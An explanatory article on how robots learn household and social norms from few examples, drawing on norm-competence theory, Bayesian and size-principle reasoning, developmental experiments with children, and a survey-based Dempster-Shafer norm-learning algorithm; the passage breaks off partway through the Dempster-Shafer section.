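# How robots and artificial agents learn context-dependent social norms from a few examples

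## What norm learning asks of a robot, and why few examples are a problem

Norm learning is the area of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can work out what people in a particular setting allow, forbid or require. It draws on psychological research into how people pick up unwritten rules, and on algorithms from machine learning. Engineers can write some rules into a machine before they deliver it, but norms change as members enter and leave a community (Sarathy, 2019, *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*), so a fixed list goes out of date. The machine has to keep learning where it is used, from whatever evidence people there give it, which is usually very little.

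Suppose a care robot starts work on a Monday in the house of an eighty-year-old woman. Her daughter lives with her, a grandson does his homework in the study, and a nurse comes in the mornings. At nine the robot rolls towards the bathroom with clean towels, and the daughter calls out, "Not while she's in there!" An hour later, when the bathroom is empty, the robot takes the towels in and nobody objects.

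A *norm* is a rule, shared in a community, that an action is permitted, forbidden or required in a given context. Which of these three applies is the norm's *deontic type*, and the household's norm is a prohibition. The *context* is the set of features that decide which norms apply, such as the place, the activity, people's roles and who is present. Here the context includes more than the room, because the same door is off limits at nine and open at ten. The daughter's call is a *sanction*, a visible response that marks an action as a violation. It is also an *example*, one unit of evidence for the robot. In other studies, an example may be a yes-or-no answer, a demonstration or a spoken instruction.

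Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same case, a domestic robot for which a privacy norm applies at the door of a bathroom that may be occupied but not at the kitchen door. They note that expert demonstrations are difficult to collect for every task and context. A manufacturer can avoid this problem with a cruder rule. The company 1X promises buyers of its humanoid home robot NEO that they can mark rooms as forbidden. As the Czech technology site SMARTmania observes in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the robot then never enters a marked bathroom, even to clean it.

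### Norms, habits, preferences and physical limits

Many of the regularities the robot sees in the house are not norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that other members follow it. This demand separates a norm from a mere regularity. For example, many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do expect one another to queue for coffee.

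A robot can also mistake a personal preference for a norm. If the grandmother likes the radio on low while she eats, a good carer remembers it, but a robot that concludes that the household requires a radio at mealtimes has *over-learned*, meaning it has inferred a norm that the community does not have. Physical limits can mislead a robot in the same way. Everyone in the house walks upright because of human anatomy, but a robot could wrongly infer that a norm requires it.

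Malle and his co-authors deliberately leave sanctions out of the definition of a norm. A community may follow a norm so consistently that nobody has ever had to enforce it, and a robot that learns only from rebukes will miss that norm.

People seem to distinguish norms from desires easily. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of everyday places and asked some what one is supposed to do there and others what they would want to do there. The two sets of answers overlapped but differed clearly. One explanation, from *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), is that people treat a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in the same social context, while desires vary from person to person.

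### What a norm-competent agent needs

The 2019 paper by Malle, Bello and Scheutz sets out what an artificial agent would need to hold norms in anything like the human way. The requirements concern the format in which it stores norms and how it organises, activates and learns them.

A norm's representation needs at least an action, a context and a deontic type, written as 𝔻(A, C). But people also grade norms. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people widely agreed that "frowned upon" is weaker than "unacceptable", which is weaker than "forbidden". The 2019 proposal therefore lets 𝔻 take any value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). A second quantity, prevalence, measures how many people comply. It can fall even while people continue to demand the behavior. The grades matter most when norms conflict. If the care robot hears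 a fall at night, it must check on the grandmother and must also stay out of her bedroom, and it can choose sensibly only if it has stored which violation is worse.

A robot that has stored norms must also recall the right ones at the right moment. Comparing every planned action with every known norm would soon overload it, so Malle and colleagues propose that it use context to select norms. They describe two ways this might work. The robot could collect features (tiles, running water, a closed door) until one context is clearly the most likely, and then load the norms for that context. Or each feature could activate its own norms without the robot deciding where it is, on the assumption that features which occur together will activate the right set. Nobody knew which of the two people use. Malle and colleagues also expect norms to form a network, with a core of strong, widely shared ones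 and a looser periphery.

How well a norm learned in one place carries over to another depends on whether it is a requirement or a prohibition. The 2019 paper reported that 95% of the requirements people listed for everyday scenes were unique to one scene. In the 2021 experiments, which covered eight scenes, 87.5% of the ten most common requirements per scene were unique to that scene, but only 48.8% of the prohibitions were. Other participants, whom Malle and colleagues showed norms borrowed from different scenes, accepted about 51% of the borrowed requirements and 68% of the borrowed prohibitions. The 2019 figure therefore probably overstates how specific norms are to one scene, and a robot has somewhat better grounds for applying a prohibition in a new room than a requirement. However, the scenes included a beach and a boardroom, which differ more than two rooms of a house do.

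A 2019 paper described sophisticated scene understanding as out of reach for artificial agents. That is now dated, since models that combine vision and language control home robots, but telling similar situations apart is still hard. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test of household robots in which alerts can have several causes, the best model scored 61.9%. Models did something prohibited more than twice as often as they failed to do something required. Often the model shut off the stove before checking why the alarm was sounding.

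As for learning, Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence, and each has a hole in it:

- Explicit instruction is the most direct, but people seldom state norms aloud, and when they do they leave the context half specified.
- Watching what people do reveals requirements fairly well, and even two- and three-year-olds learn this way. It reveals almost nothing about prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing that an observer could see.
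- The consequences of behaviour help to separate norms from desires. Waiting in line for ice cream costs the person something, which suggests a norm; eating the ice cream does not.
- Disapproval exposes a prohibition at once, but only after someone has broken it, and it is rarest in the well-behaved communities where one would most like to train a robot. Praise for ordinary compliance is rarer still.

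The algorithms of the time had further gaps. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to infer a *reward function*, a numerical score that the people observed appear to be maximising. Without additions, it cannot distinguish norms that bind everyone from norms that bind only some roles. After learning from pupils in a classroom, for example, it would classify the teacher as breaking the rules. The authors would rather avoid having robots learn by trial and error among real people. They settle on a hybrid, in which designers supply a starting set of norms that the robot revises through instruction, observation, feedback and asking questions.

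### Thirty questions

Simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion about a starting package. Say the house has five rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom, bathroom, study) and the robot can do six things (vacuum, play the radio, make calls on a loudspeaker, dust, fold laundry and water plants). The household either permits each action in each room or does not, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 yes-or-no questions. If the answers are independent, there are 2³⁰ possible sets of answers, about a billion, and one of them describes this household.

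No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates. A learner that treats each question separately therefore needs at least 30 examples, even if everyone answers correctly. After 29 answers, two candidates are left that differ only on, say, the radio in the study, and the earlier answers don't help the learner choose between them. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem: if all possible rules are equally likely, no prediction method beats any other, including random guessing, on cases outside the training examples.

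Real houses have even more possibilities. If it also matters whether anyone is in the room, the 30 questions become 60, and the billion possible sets of answers become more than a quintillion. If the robot must distinguish forbidden, optional and required actions, even the original 30 questions have about 200 trillion.

Now suppose the robot sorts its actions into three loud ones and three quiet ones. It assumes that quiet actions are fine everywhere and that loud actions are forbidden wherever people study and nowhere else.

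| What the robot assumes | Candidates left | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each question stands alone | 2³⁰, about a billion | 30 |
| Loud actions are forbidden exactly where people study, but it does not know which rooms those are | 2⁵ = 32 | 5 |
| The same, and it can recognise a study by sight, but does not know whether this household has the rule | 2 | 1 |

The drop from 30 examples to one comes from shrinking the *hypothesis space*, the set of candidate rules that a learner can consider, not from using the evidence better. But the true rule may lie outside the smaller space. If this family allows the radio in the study but bans the vacuum cleaner there, none of the 32 candidates is right, and more examples will not help. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that a small space of simple hypotheses is easy to search but often cannot represent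 a real problem, so successful methods use prior knowledge to decide which part of a large space to keep.

The robot's vocabulary also matters, because the rule about noise is short only if the robot already has the concept "loud". Without that concept, the same norm is a list of separate bans. The usual advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits the evidence doesn't solve this problem, because a rule that is simple in one set of terms can be complicated in another, as the textbook shows with a worked example.

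*Few-shot learning* (learning from a handful of examples) and *one-shot learning* (learning from a single one) therefore always depend on something supplied beforehand. This may be a hypothesis space, or a *prior*, which is how probable the learner considers each candidate rule before it sees any evidence. It may be earlier training. *A Complete Survey on Contemporary Methods, Emerging Paradigms and Hybrid Approaches* (2024) reports that few-shot methods typically draw on knowledge from similar tasks. Or it may be a teacher who has already done the generalising. If the daughter says "no noise where anyone is working", a robot that can interpret the sentence can answer all thirty questions.

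Current models are good at using rules they are given. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test for home robots, gives each model the household's rules in writing. When researchers reversed the relevant rules in 57 cases where a model had succeeded, the model succeeded again in 56. This is good evidence that the models follow the rules they are given and do not simply fall back on custom, but it does not show whether they could have found the rules themselves. Because a system may be given rules it did not learn, the number of examples alone is a poor measure of *sample efficiency*, how much a system learns correctly per example. Judging sample efficiency also requires knowing what counted as an example, who supplied the candidate rules, how the system identified the context, and how far the norm carried over to new cases.

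### Weighing uncertain evidence

Even with a short list of candidate norms, the robot has to update its confidence in each one as evidence comes in. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a norm exists by how many times more likely the evidence is if the norm exists than if it does not.

Say the robot starts out 20% confident that the household forbids noise in the study, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then sees the nurse step out of the study to take a phone call. If the norm exists, she would do that 90% of the time; if not, perhaps 30% of the time, for privacy. The evidence is three times likelier under the norm, the odds become 3 to 4, and confidence rises to 43%. If the daughter and the grandson independently do the same, it reaches 87%. A rebuke works faster. Suppose that people object to noise half the time when there is such a norm and 1% of the time when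 there is none. The ratio is then 50, and a single rebuke takes the robot from 20% to 93%. (The figures are invented, but the contrast between a habit and a sanction does not depend on their exact values.)

The robot may also doubt the person who rebukes it. Suppose the rebuke comes from the grandson, who enjoys ordering the robot about and would object a quarter of the time even if there were no norm. The ratio then falls from 50 to 2, and the robot's confidence that the norm exists reaches only 33%.

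A robot may also be unsure of the context. Suppose it is 93% confident that noise is forbidden in the study, but it is standing in the doorway and is only 60% sure that this counts as being in the study. If noise is fine in the hall, the robot should put the chance that noise is forbidden where it stands at about 56%. Who is present can raise similar doubt, because a norm may apply to the family but not the nurse, or to people but not robots. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* explores the idea that people work out whom a norm covers from the evidence, without needing an inborn bias against outsiders.

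In practice, these doubts occur together. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, imagine a newcomer to a library who reads a sign against talking, hears some people whisper and others talk loudly, and sees a child run past the shelves. Their learner weights each source by its reliability, including the reliability of context detection, and gives each norm an *uncertainty interval*, a pair of numbers, instead of a single probability. They point out that two otherwise identical agents can watch the same sequence of actions and learn different norms if one is less sure which room it is in.

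## Experiments with children and adults: how few examples people need

Psychologists who want to know how fast people learn a norm usually have to invent one, so that they can control and count every piece of evidence people receive. Malle and colleagues asked adults what one is supposed to do on a beach or in a boardroom. The adults had known those norms for years, so their answers show what people know, not how much evidence they needed to learn it. Most experiments with invented norms involve children of about three, and researchers usually measure whether a child objects when someone else breaks the rule.

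### A puppet plays the game wrong

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, used a game called daxing. An adult showed a child a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end and used a small bat to push a building block across the board into the gutter. The adult called this daxing. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter by itself, but treated this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a hand puppet called Max came back, announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good options and named neither. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tipped the board in the same way.

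Twenty-four two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds each did two tasks in which Max made a mistake and two in which the same act was not a mistake. The researchers separated normative protest ("It does not go like this!") from commands such as "Take the stick!", which may express only what the child wants. Three-year-olds made significantly more normative protests when Max's act was a mistake. Two-year-olds did not, but they did object more to the mistakes when the researchers also counted commands. Children who had readily corrected Max in some warm-up tasks also protested more later, so some of the silent children may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to say so.

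These children had more than a single example to learn from. They had seen one right action and one wrong one, heard a name for the game and taken a turn themselves. Max then performed the same wrong action they had seen, so the children had to apply the norm to a new player but not to a new kind of mistake.

A further experiment tested whether children tie the norm to its context. The adult and the child first built things with blocks and then used the blocks in a daxing game. One block, half red and half blue, served as a die, and a player could put another block through a hole in a wall only when blue came up. Then Max arrived, said either that he would dax too or that he would not dax but build, and started building. Each statement was used in half of the tasks. The 24 three-year-olds protested far more when he had said he would dax, so one sentence from Max was enough to change whether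 they applied the game's norm to him. Another 24 children, all two-year-olds, played a simpler version without the die. They showed the same pattern but made too few normative protests for the researchers to analyse.

### Learning without being told

The adult in the daxing game named the activity and pointed out the mistake. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed 64 three-year-olds four new actions with odd objects, but nobody named the actions or said how they should be done.

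The experimenters varied two other things. With half the children, the adult made eye contact, used the child's name and performed the action for the child's benefit. The other half watched a stranger do it for himself at the next table. In each half, the adult either handled the objects as if he knew them well, or looked puzzled ("Huh, what's that?") and seemed to make the action up on the spot. The action was the same every time.

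Children protested more often when the adult seemed to know what he was doing, but whether he taught them made no difference. They objected to Max's alternative in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed familiar with the objects, and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Of the 16 children who only watched a confident stranger, without being taught, 14 objected at least once.

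The children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they may have protested only when Max departed from what they had just done themselves. Schmidt and his co-authors checked this by comparing tasks in which the child had copied the action in full. In those tasks, children still protested 70% of the time after a confident performance and 42% after an improvised one.

Each example in this experiment was one performance by one adult, with no mention of rules, which is close to the least evidence a learner could get. But the children also objected in more than a quarter of the tasks in which the adult was visibly improvising, where there was no norm to learn.

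Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, followed this up by removing the remaining hints that a norm existed. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds divided equally among three conditions. In the first, an adult took objects out of her own bag and used one to move another. The object she used was either a manufactured tool or something like a branch. In the second, the experimenter found junk on the child's chair and dropped it into a trash bag. An adult later pulled a piece of bark and a hooked branch out of the bag, laughed, and used the branch to pull the bark towards herself. The puppet then got the same result in a different way.

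| Average number of tasks with protest, out of four | Adult shows the child | Child watches a stranger | Stranger does it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a trash bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In the junk experiment, children objected to the puppet in about 22% of tasks after seeing a deliberate action and about 5% after seeing an accident. If they had simply wanted the puppet to repeat what they had seen, they would have objected equally often in both cases. The children who objected were over-learning, inferring a norm where there was none.

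The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these numbers support, though. Children raised no objection in more than three quarters of the deliberate junk tasks. The researchers also counted some mild responses as protest, such as showing the puppet the adult's way without calling it right, or telling the experimenter that the puppet did it differently. Some children probably did infer a norm but were too shy to object, and nobody knows how many.

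### What strengthens or limits the inference

Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, argue that inferring a norm too readily does a child little harm, provided the child drops it when others don't follow it. A child who keeps demanding something that nobody else cares about risks rebuke or even exclusion. Their experiment therefore measured persistence. Forty-eight three-year-olds saw an adult perform an action and name it, either for the child's benefit or the adult's own. Five puppets then came in one after another, and each did it differently from the adult.

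As in the 2011 experiment, whether the adult had taught the action made no difference with the first puppet. With the second, the taught children made normative protests in more of the two tasks (0.42 on average, compared with 0.13 for the other children), but they gave no more commands or hints. The researchers found no difference from the third puppet on. Teaching therefore seems to affect how firmly a child holds a norm, but not whether the child infers it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the taught children start with higher odds that the norm holds and need more contrary evidence to lower those odds. However, the effect is small and rests on one comparison. The experiment also measured protest rather than belief, so a child who had gone quiet by the fourth puppet may have changed her mind or lost interest.

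Location can mark a context, just as words can. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which familiar objects had their ordinary use at one location and a special role in a game at another. Someone then used an object in the ordinary way, which was correct at the first location and a mistake at the second. Butler and his co-authors cite this experiment as evidence that children are flexible about where a norm applies.

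Children can treat a group's habit as a norm for its members. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, told children aged 4 to 13 about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as which berries they ate. Although nobody mentioned a rule, the children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry, and the younger ones disapproved more. It didn't matter whether the groups were competing or cooperating. The children reasoned from what the group did, not from what the individual usually did.

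Children distinguish between some kinds of rules. Rakoczy and colleagues review interview studies in which preschool children considered conventional rules easier to change, and more dependent on context, than moral ones. Five-year-olds know that a person could break the rule against bathing in clothes but could not break the law of nature that keeps humans from flying. Butler and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that three-year-olds enforce norms differently depending on the kind of norm and who breaks it. But all the puppet experiments described here use arbitrary rules, so their numbers are a poor guide to how fast a child learns a rule about hurting people.

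### Does protest show a grasp of norms?

Researchers disagree about how much children's protest can prove, and Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) examine what the method can reveal in *Young children's protest*. Several simpler explanations would predict much of the same behaviour, and the experiments rule out some of them better than others.

Children might object to Max only because they prefer pushing the block to tipping it. The control conditions are good evidence against this, because Max does exactly the same thing in them and children object far less often. Children might also have got into the habit of correcting Max during the warm-up, but that habit should show up equally in every condition.

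The child may be objecting to a mismatch between what Max says and what he does, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. In the experiment with the die, the conditions differed only in what Max announced. A child who knew nothing of rules could still complain that Max said he would dax and then built a tower. The 2011 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues avoids this problem because Max announced no game and said only "Now I have that."

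Alternatively, the child may have learned how the activity usually goes and dislike surprises. But three-year-olds use words such as "must" and "wrong", which express more than surprise. Two-year-olds rarely do, so their behaviour fits either account. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, found that infants correct others well before the age at which children talk about rules. Either children begin to grasp norms very early, or they can correct someone without grasping a norm.

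*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different objection, which would hold even if children understood the games perfectly. The rules of a game are constitutive, which means they define the activity, so someone who moves a bishop like a rook is not playing chess. A norm such as queuing regulates how people treat each other, and people negotiate it as they go. On this view, understanding the rules of a game is little evidence of understanding social norms, and children's play in natural settings shows that they don't treat norms as a fixed code. Rakoczy and colleagues see more in the games, because they think the ability to assign functions to objects collectively, as chess players do when they count a piece of wood as a queen, is central to human institutions. They also mention the suggestion that games may be special because they depend less on the rest of social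 life than property does, for example.

The children meet part of the definition of a norm given earlier, since they demand that others conform. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) emphasise that children apply a game's rules to anyone who plays, including themselves. But a game has few possible moves and often a name that makes clear when its rules apply. A household's norms usually have neither, so three-year-olds may not learn them as quickly.

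### How far a rule reaches

Someone who learns that an action is forbidden still has to work out how far the rule extends. Suppose the daughter objects three times to the care robot's vacuuming, each time in a room where somebody is resting. The household may forbid only vacuuming near people who are resting, or all noise near them. Hearing that the radio is fine would rule out a ban on all noise, but nobody has told the robot this. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that people seldom give this kind of information. Outside the law, they rarely state a rule's full scope, and young children mostly hear "no!" and "don't!" from their parents.

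Suppose there are four rooms in which people rest. The narrow rule forbids vacuuming in each of them, which makes 4 cases. The wide rule also forbids playing the radio and making loudspeaker calls there, which makes 3 × 4 = 12. Assume that each example is drawn at random from the cases that the true rule forbids. Any particular vacuuming case then has a 1 in 4 chance of being the next example if the narrow rule is true, and a 1 in 12 chance if the wide rule is true. One example of vacuuming therefore favours the narrow rule by 3 to 1, and three such examples favour it by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

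Psychologists call this the *size principle*. For a rule *h* that covers size(*h*) cases, the probability of *n* examples that all fit it is

P(examples | *h*) = (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ

so each further example multiplies the smaller rule's advantage. The reasoning is the same as for a suspicious coincidence. If the household forbade all noise, it would be odd for the vacuum cleaner to come up every time.

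The 27 to 1 ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, so a learner who began by thinking the wide rule nine times as likely ends up favouring the narrow rule by just 3 to 1. A single objection to the radio would eliminate the narrow rule, because that objection has zero probability under it.

The result also depends on where the examples are assumed to come from. If vacuuming is the only noisy thing the robot has done, the daughter has had no chance to object to anything else. Both rules then predict three objections to vacuuming equally well, so the evidence favours neither. A robot that learns from rebukes of its own actions will often be in this position, and would be wrong to conclude that the radio is allowed.

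### Do people follow the size principle?

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) applied the size principle to an old puzzle in moral psychology, which is why many moral rules forbid people to cause an outcome but not to let it happen. Some psychologists trace such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar like the one some linguists propose for language. Nichols and his co-authors argue that a learner could infer them from little evidence. A rule against causing a harm covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it, so if every example is a case of causing, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

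Judgment Misguided's blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the experiments, in which participants saw sample violations where a person did something that caused an outcome. Participants extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes, but not to cases where a person failed to prevent an outcome. Similarly, someone who had learned that children must not leave toys on the stairs might see no violation when a child walks past a toy that a brother left there.

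Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one sample violation was enough in these experiments. This is a little hard to explain with the size principle, because if the narrow rule is half the size of the wide one, a single example favours it only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn to expect rules to concern actions, rather than being born with that expectation, because most of the rules they meet do. Philosophers call a general belief of this kind an *overhypothesis*. Similarly, someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found a single colour in each needs to draw only one marble from a new bag to guess the colour of the rest.

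Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly, by changing how many cases the narrow rule covered. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants. In three conditions, two groups called Hibbles and Glerks shared the island, and the violators' group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the population. In a fourth, that group lived there alone. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The researchers pointed out four ribbon-wearers from one group and said of each, "This is against the rule." They never said what was allowed. The adults then judged whether the rule applied to a ribbon-wearer from the other group. When the violators' group makes up 20% of the island, a rule for that group alone covers a fifth as many cases as a rule for everyone, so four examples favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. At 80%, they favour it by only about 2.4 to 1.

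The researchers also ran the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children aged five to eight. The table compares the share of judgments that extended the rule to the other group with the prediction of a model that starts with no preference for either rule.

| Violators' share of the island | Model without bias | Adults | Children aged 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
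| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' answers shifted in the right direction. The children's average combines age groups that responded differently. Seven- and eight-year-olds confined the rule to the violators' group in 33% of usable trials when that group was small and in 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 8% and 15%, respectively. They mostly applied the rule to everybody, although their own statements of the rule showed some sensitivity to group size. Using group size to decide whom a rule covers develops late compared with other kinds of statistical learning. By about three and a half, children can use the make-up of a population to infer what somebody likes. One possible reason for the delay is that children expect norms to hold for others but regard preferences as personal.

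Partington and colleagues explain the gap between people and the model by an *inclusive bias*, meaning that people expect a rule to apply to everyone until they learn otherwise. But one fixed bias doesn't fit the adult figures well. If the percentages are treated as degrees of confidence, adults would have to start out favouring the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 to produce 28% in the 20% condition. The 50% condition would require only about 10 to 1, and the 80% condition about 2 to 1.

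The three figures fit better if adults have no bias but give the four violations much less weight than four independent examples. If the four together count as 0.6 of one example, the model predicts 28%, 40% and 47%. A viewer may well treat four ribbon-wearers pointed out in a row as one example repeated four times. However, this weight was chosen after the fact to fit only three numbers. The account also predicts that half of adults would extend the rule to outsiders when the island had only one group, but about 70% did, so there may be some inclusive bias as well. Either way, a robot that applied the size principle at full strength would be far more confident in narrow rules than people are.

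Earlier experiments with Hibbles and Glerks had suggested the opposite bias, towards confining rules to a group. In a 2021 meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, the same three researchers argue that those studies were wrong to compare children's answers with guessing. If all the evidence concerns one group, a good learner should infer a rule for that group, so giving that answer more often than chance is no sign of bias. The answers of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 looked reasonable when judged against what the evidence supports.

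The argument about standards is sound, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks because a rational learner and a child with a group bias give the same answer when all the evidence points to a narrow rule. None of the older studies varied group size directly, so they could not distinguish between the two. In the experiment that did, five- and six-year-olds did not take group size into account in their judgments.

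How people present the evidence may matter too. Compared with younger children, older children are less inclined to confine a norm to a group when researchers describe what the group generally does, but more inclined to do so when researchers point out individual violations. The size principle has a neat derivation, but Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describes its status as a general law of how people generalise as far from settled.

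### A yardstick in four parts

These experiments provide four measures on which to compare a machine with people.

| Measure | How people did | What weakens the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | After one performance by a confident adult, three-year-olds objected to a different action in 62% of tasks | They also objected in 28% of tasks when the adult was improvising |
| Correct scope | Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds narrowed a rule more when the violators came from a small group | Nobody had fixed the true rule, so the answers could only be more or less reasonable |
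| Sensitivity to context | Three-year-olds objected to building when Max had said he would dax, and hardly ever when he had said he would build | Max named the context aloud |
| Revision after contrary evidence | Teaching kept normative protest higher up to the second of five non-conforming puppets | Children may have gone quiet without changing their minds |

The number of examples a learner needs means little unless we also count the false norms it learns. A robot that treated everything it saw as a norm would learn every real norm from a single example. In the 2011 experiment, children were only about twice as likely to protest when the adult had seemed familiar with the activity, so one protest from one child is weak evidence that the child has picked out a real norm.

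People also make mistakes on the basic task, so a machine that matched them would get some easy cases wrong. After four explicit violations by members of one group, the five- to eight-year-olds failed to apply the rule to a fifth member of the same group, wearing the same item, in 22% of trials. Adults failed in about 10%.

Revision is the measure with the least evidence. *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs* reports that from about age six, children consider how common a behaviour is when they judge it, except where it is a matter of personal preference. But the children did not consistently change their own views after being told what others do. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that adults treat widespread agreement as a reason to think a moral claim holds universally. That is a sensible use of evidence about scope, but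 it doesn't show how much contrary evidence would make an adult give up a norm.

### What a child brings to one example

When experimenters report that a child learned a norm from one demonstration, they don't count the experience and knowledge the child already had. At twelve waking hours a day, a three-year-old has been awake for about 13,000 hours, many of them spent with people who follow and enforce rules. The child also knows a language, understands that games have right and wrong moves, and can tell whether an adult knows what he is doing.

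The overhypothesis about rules shows how much such experience can help. Suppose nine out of ten rules a learner has met were narrow. The learner then starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a new rule is narrow, and one example that favours a narrow rule by 3 to 1 raises the odds to 27 to 1. A learner without this experience, starting at even odds, needs three such examples to become equally sure. The experienced learner therefore looks three times as efficient, even though each example gives both learners the same evidence about the new rule.

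The experimenters also make the child's task easier. They put a few objects on a table, use them in one way and have the puppet use them in another. The warm-up tasks have already shown the child that puppets make mistakes and that correcting them is fine. The child mainly has to decide whether the experimenters' way is required. This resembles the easiest version of the care robot's thirty questions, where one answer was enough.

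The experiments require little transfer. Max uses the same objects about a minute later, so children have to apply the norm to a new person but not to a new situation. In 2011, Schmidt and colleagues left open whether children would infer the same norm about different objects of the same kind, in another setting, or from another child's behaviour.

A robot that needs ten examples may be learning more from each than a child who needs one. With yes-or-no answers, one example can distinguish between two candidate rules, and ten can distinguish among 1,024.

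## Survey data: an algorithm that learns what is allowed in a library or a boardroom

In 2017 the Tufts University computer scientists Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz, the psychologist Bertram Malle and several colleagues published an algorithm that learns norms from yes-or-no survey answers. In each answer, one person says whether an action is allowed in a particular place. The algorithm keeps a separate record, with an uncertainty interval, for every action in every place. The actions in the survey came from an earlier survey. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* describes both surveys and the algorithm.

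### Eight photographs

In the earlier survey, 100 people recruited online each saw four photographs from a set of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a boardroom, a beach and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per photograph to type as many actions as they could. One group listed what one is allowed to do there, another what one is not allowed to do, and another what one is supposed to do.

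Among participants who listed what is allowed in a library, 84% mentioned reading, 68% studying and 47% sitting. These percentages are consistent with 19 respondents, which would be a small sample. The seven most common permissions in each of the eight scenes make 56 entries, and only five actions appeared in more than one scene. A companion paper describes 84% of the entries as unique, which is close to the 82% (46 of 56) that would remain if those five actions each appeared in two scenes.

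An action that nobody typed may still be acceptable, though, because people listed only what came to mind. In the later survey, 360 other people judged actions that the researchers chose. Each person saw four scenes and judged 14 actions in each. Seven were "local", the actions listed most often for that scene, and seven were "imported" from the lists for other scenes. For the library, the imported actions included eating (from the beach), washing hands (from the public bathroom) and running (from the jogging path).

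People said that 97.2% of the local actions were allowed, and 66.1% of the imported ones. The gap was much wider in the library (99% and 43%) than on the jogging path (99% and 75%), where few things are out of place. So people tell the scenes apart, but less sharply than their lists suggest. The same was true of requirements.

In their fuller 2021 report, Malle and colleagues excluded 17 people who had accepted five or fewer of the 28 local actions they saw. Removing people who disagree could inflate agreement, but the shares barely changed, to 98% and 65%.

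The algorithm learned only from the answers about permissions, which were a favourable case. People accepted imported prohibitions about as often as imported permissions, but they accepted only 83% of the local prohibitions. The answers about prohibitions would therefore have given the algorithm a much smaller difference between local and imported norms to learn from.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

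Suppose the care robot has no data about libraries and gives "talking is allowed here" a probability of 0.5. It then asks 30 people, and 15 say yes. If it stores only that probability, the value is still 0.5, even though the robot now has evidence that people are divided.

Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed, separates the two situations. It starts from a list of possibilities, here "allowed" and "not allowed", exactly one of which is true. The robot has one unit of *mass* to distribute. Ordinary probability would divide all of it between the two possibilities, but Dempster-Shafer theory also lets the robot put mass on the set "allowed or not allowed", to represent evidence that doesn't show which is true.

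Say it puts 0.5 on "allowed", 0.2 on "not allowed" and 0.3 on the undecided set. Its *belief* that talking is allowed is 0.5, the mass that directly supports this. The *plausibility* is 0.8, which is all the mass that doesn't contradict it. In general, for a set of possibilities *A*,

Bel(*A*) = the total mass on *A* and on every set inside *A*

Pl(*A*) = 1 − Bel(not *A*)

The uncertainty interval is [Bel, Pl], here [0.5, 0.8]. With no evidence, a robot assigns all its mass to the undecided set, which gives [0, 1]. Complete certainty that talking is allowed would give [1, 1].

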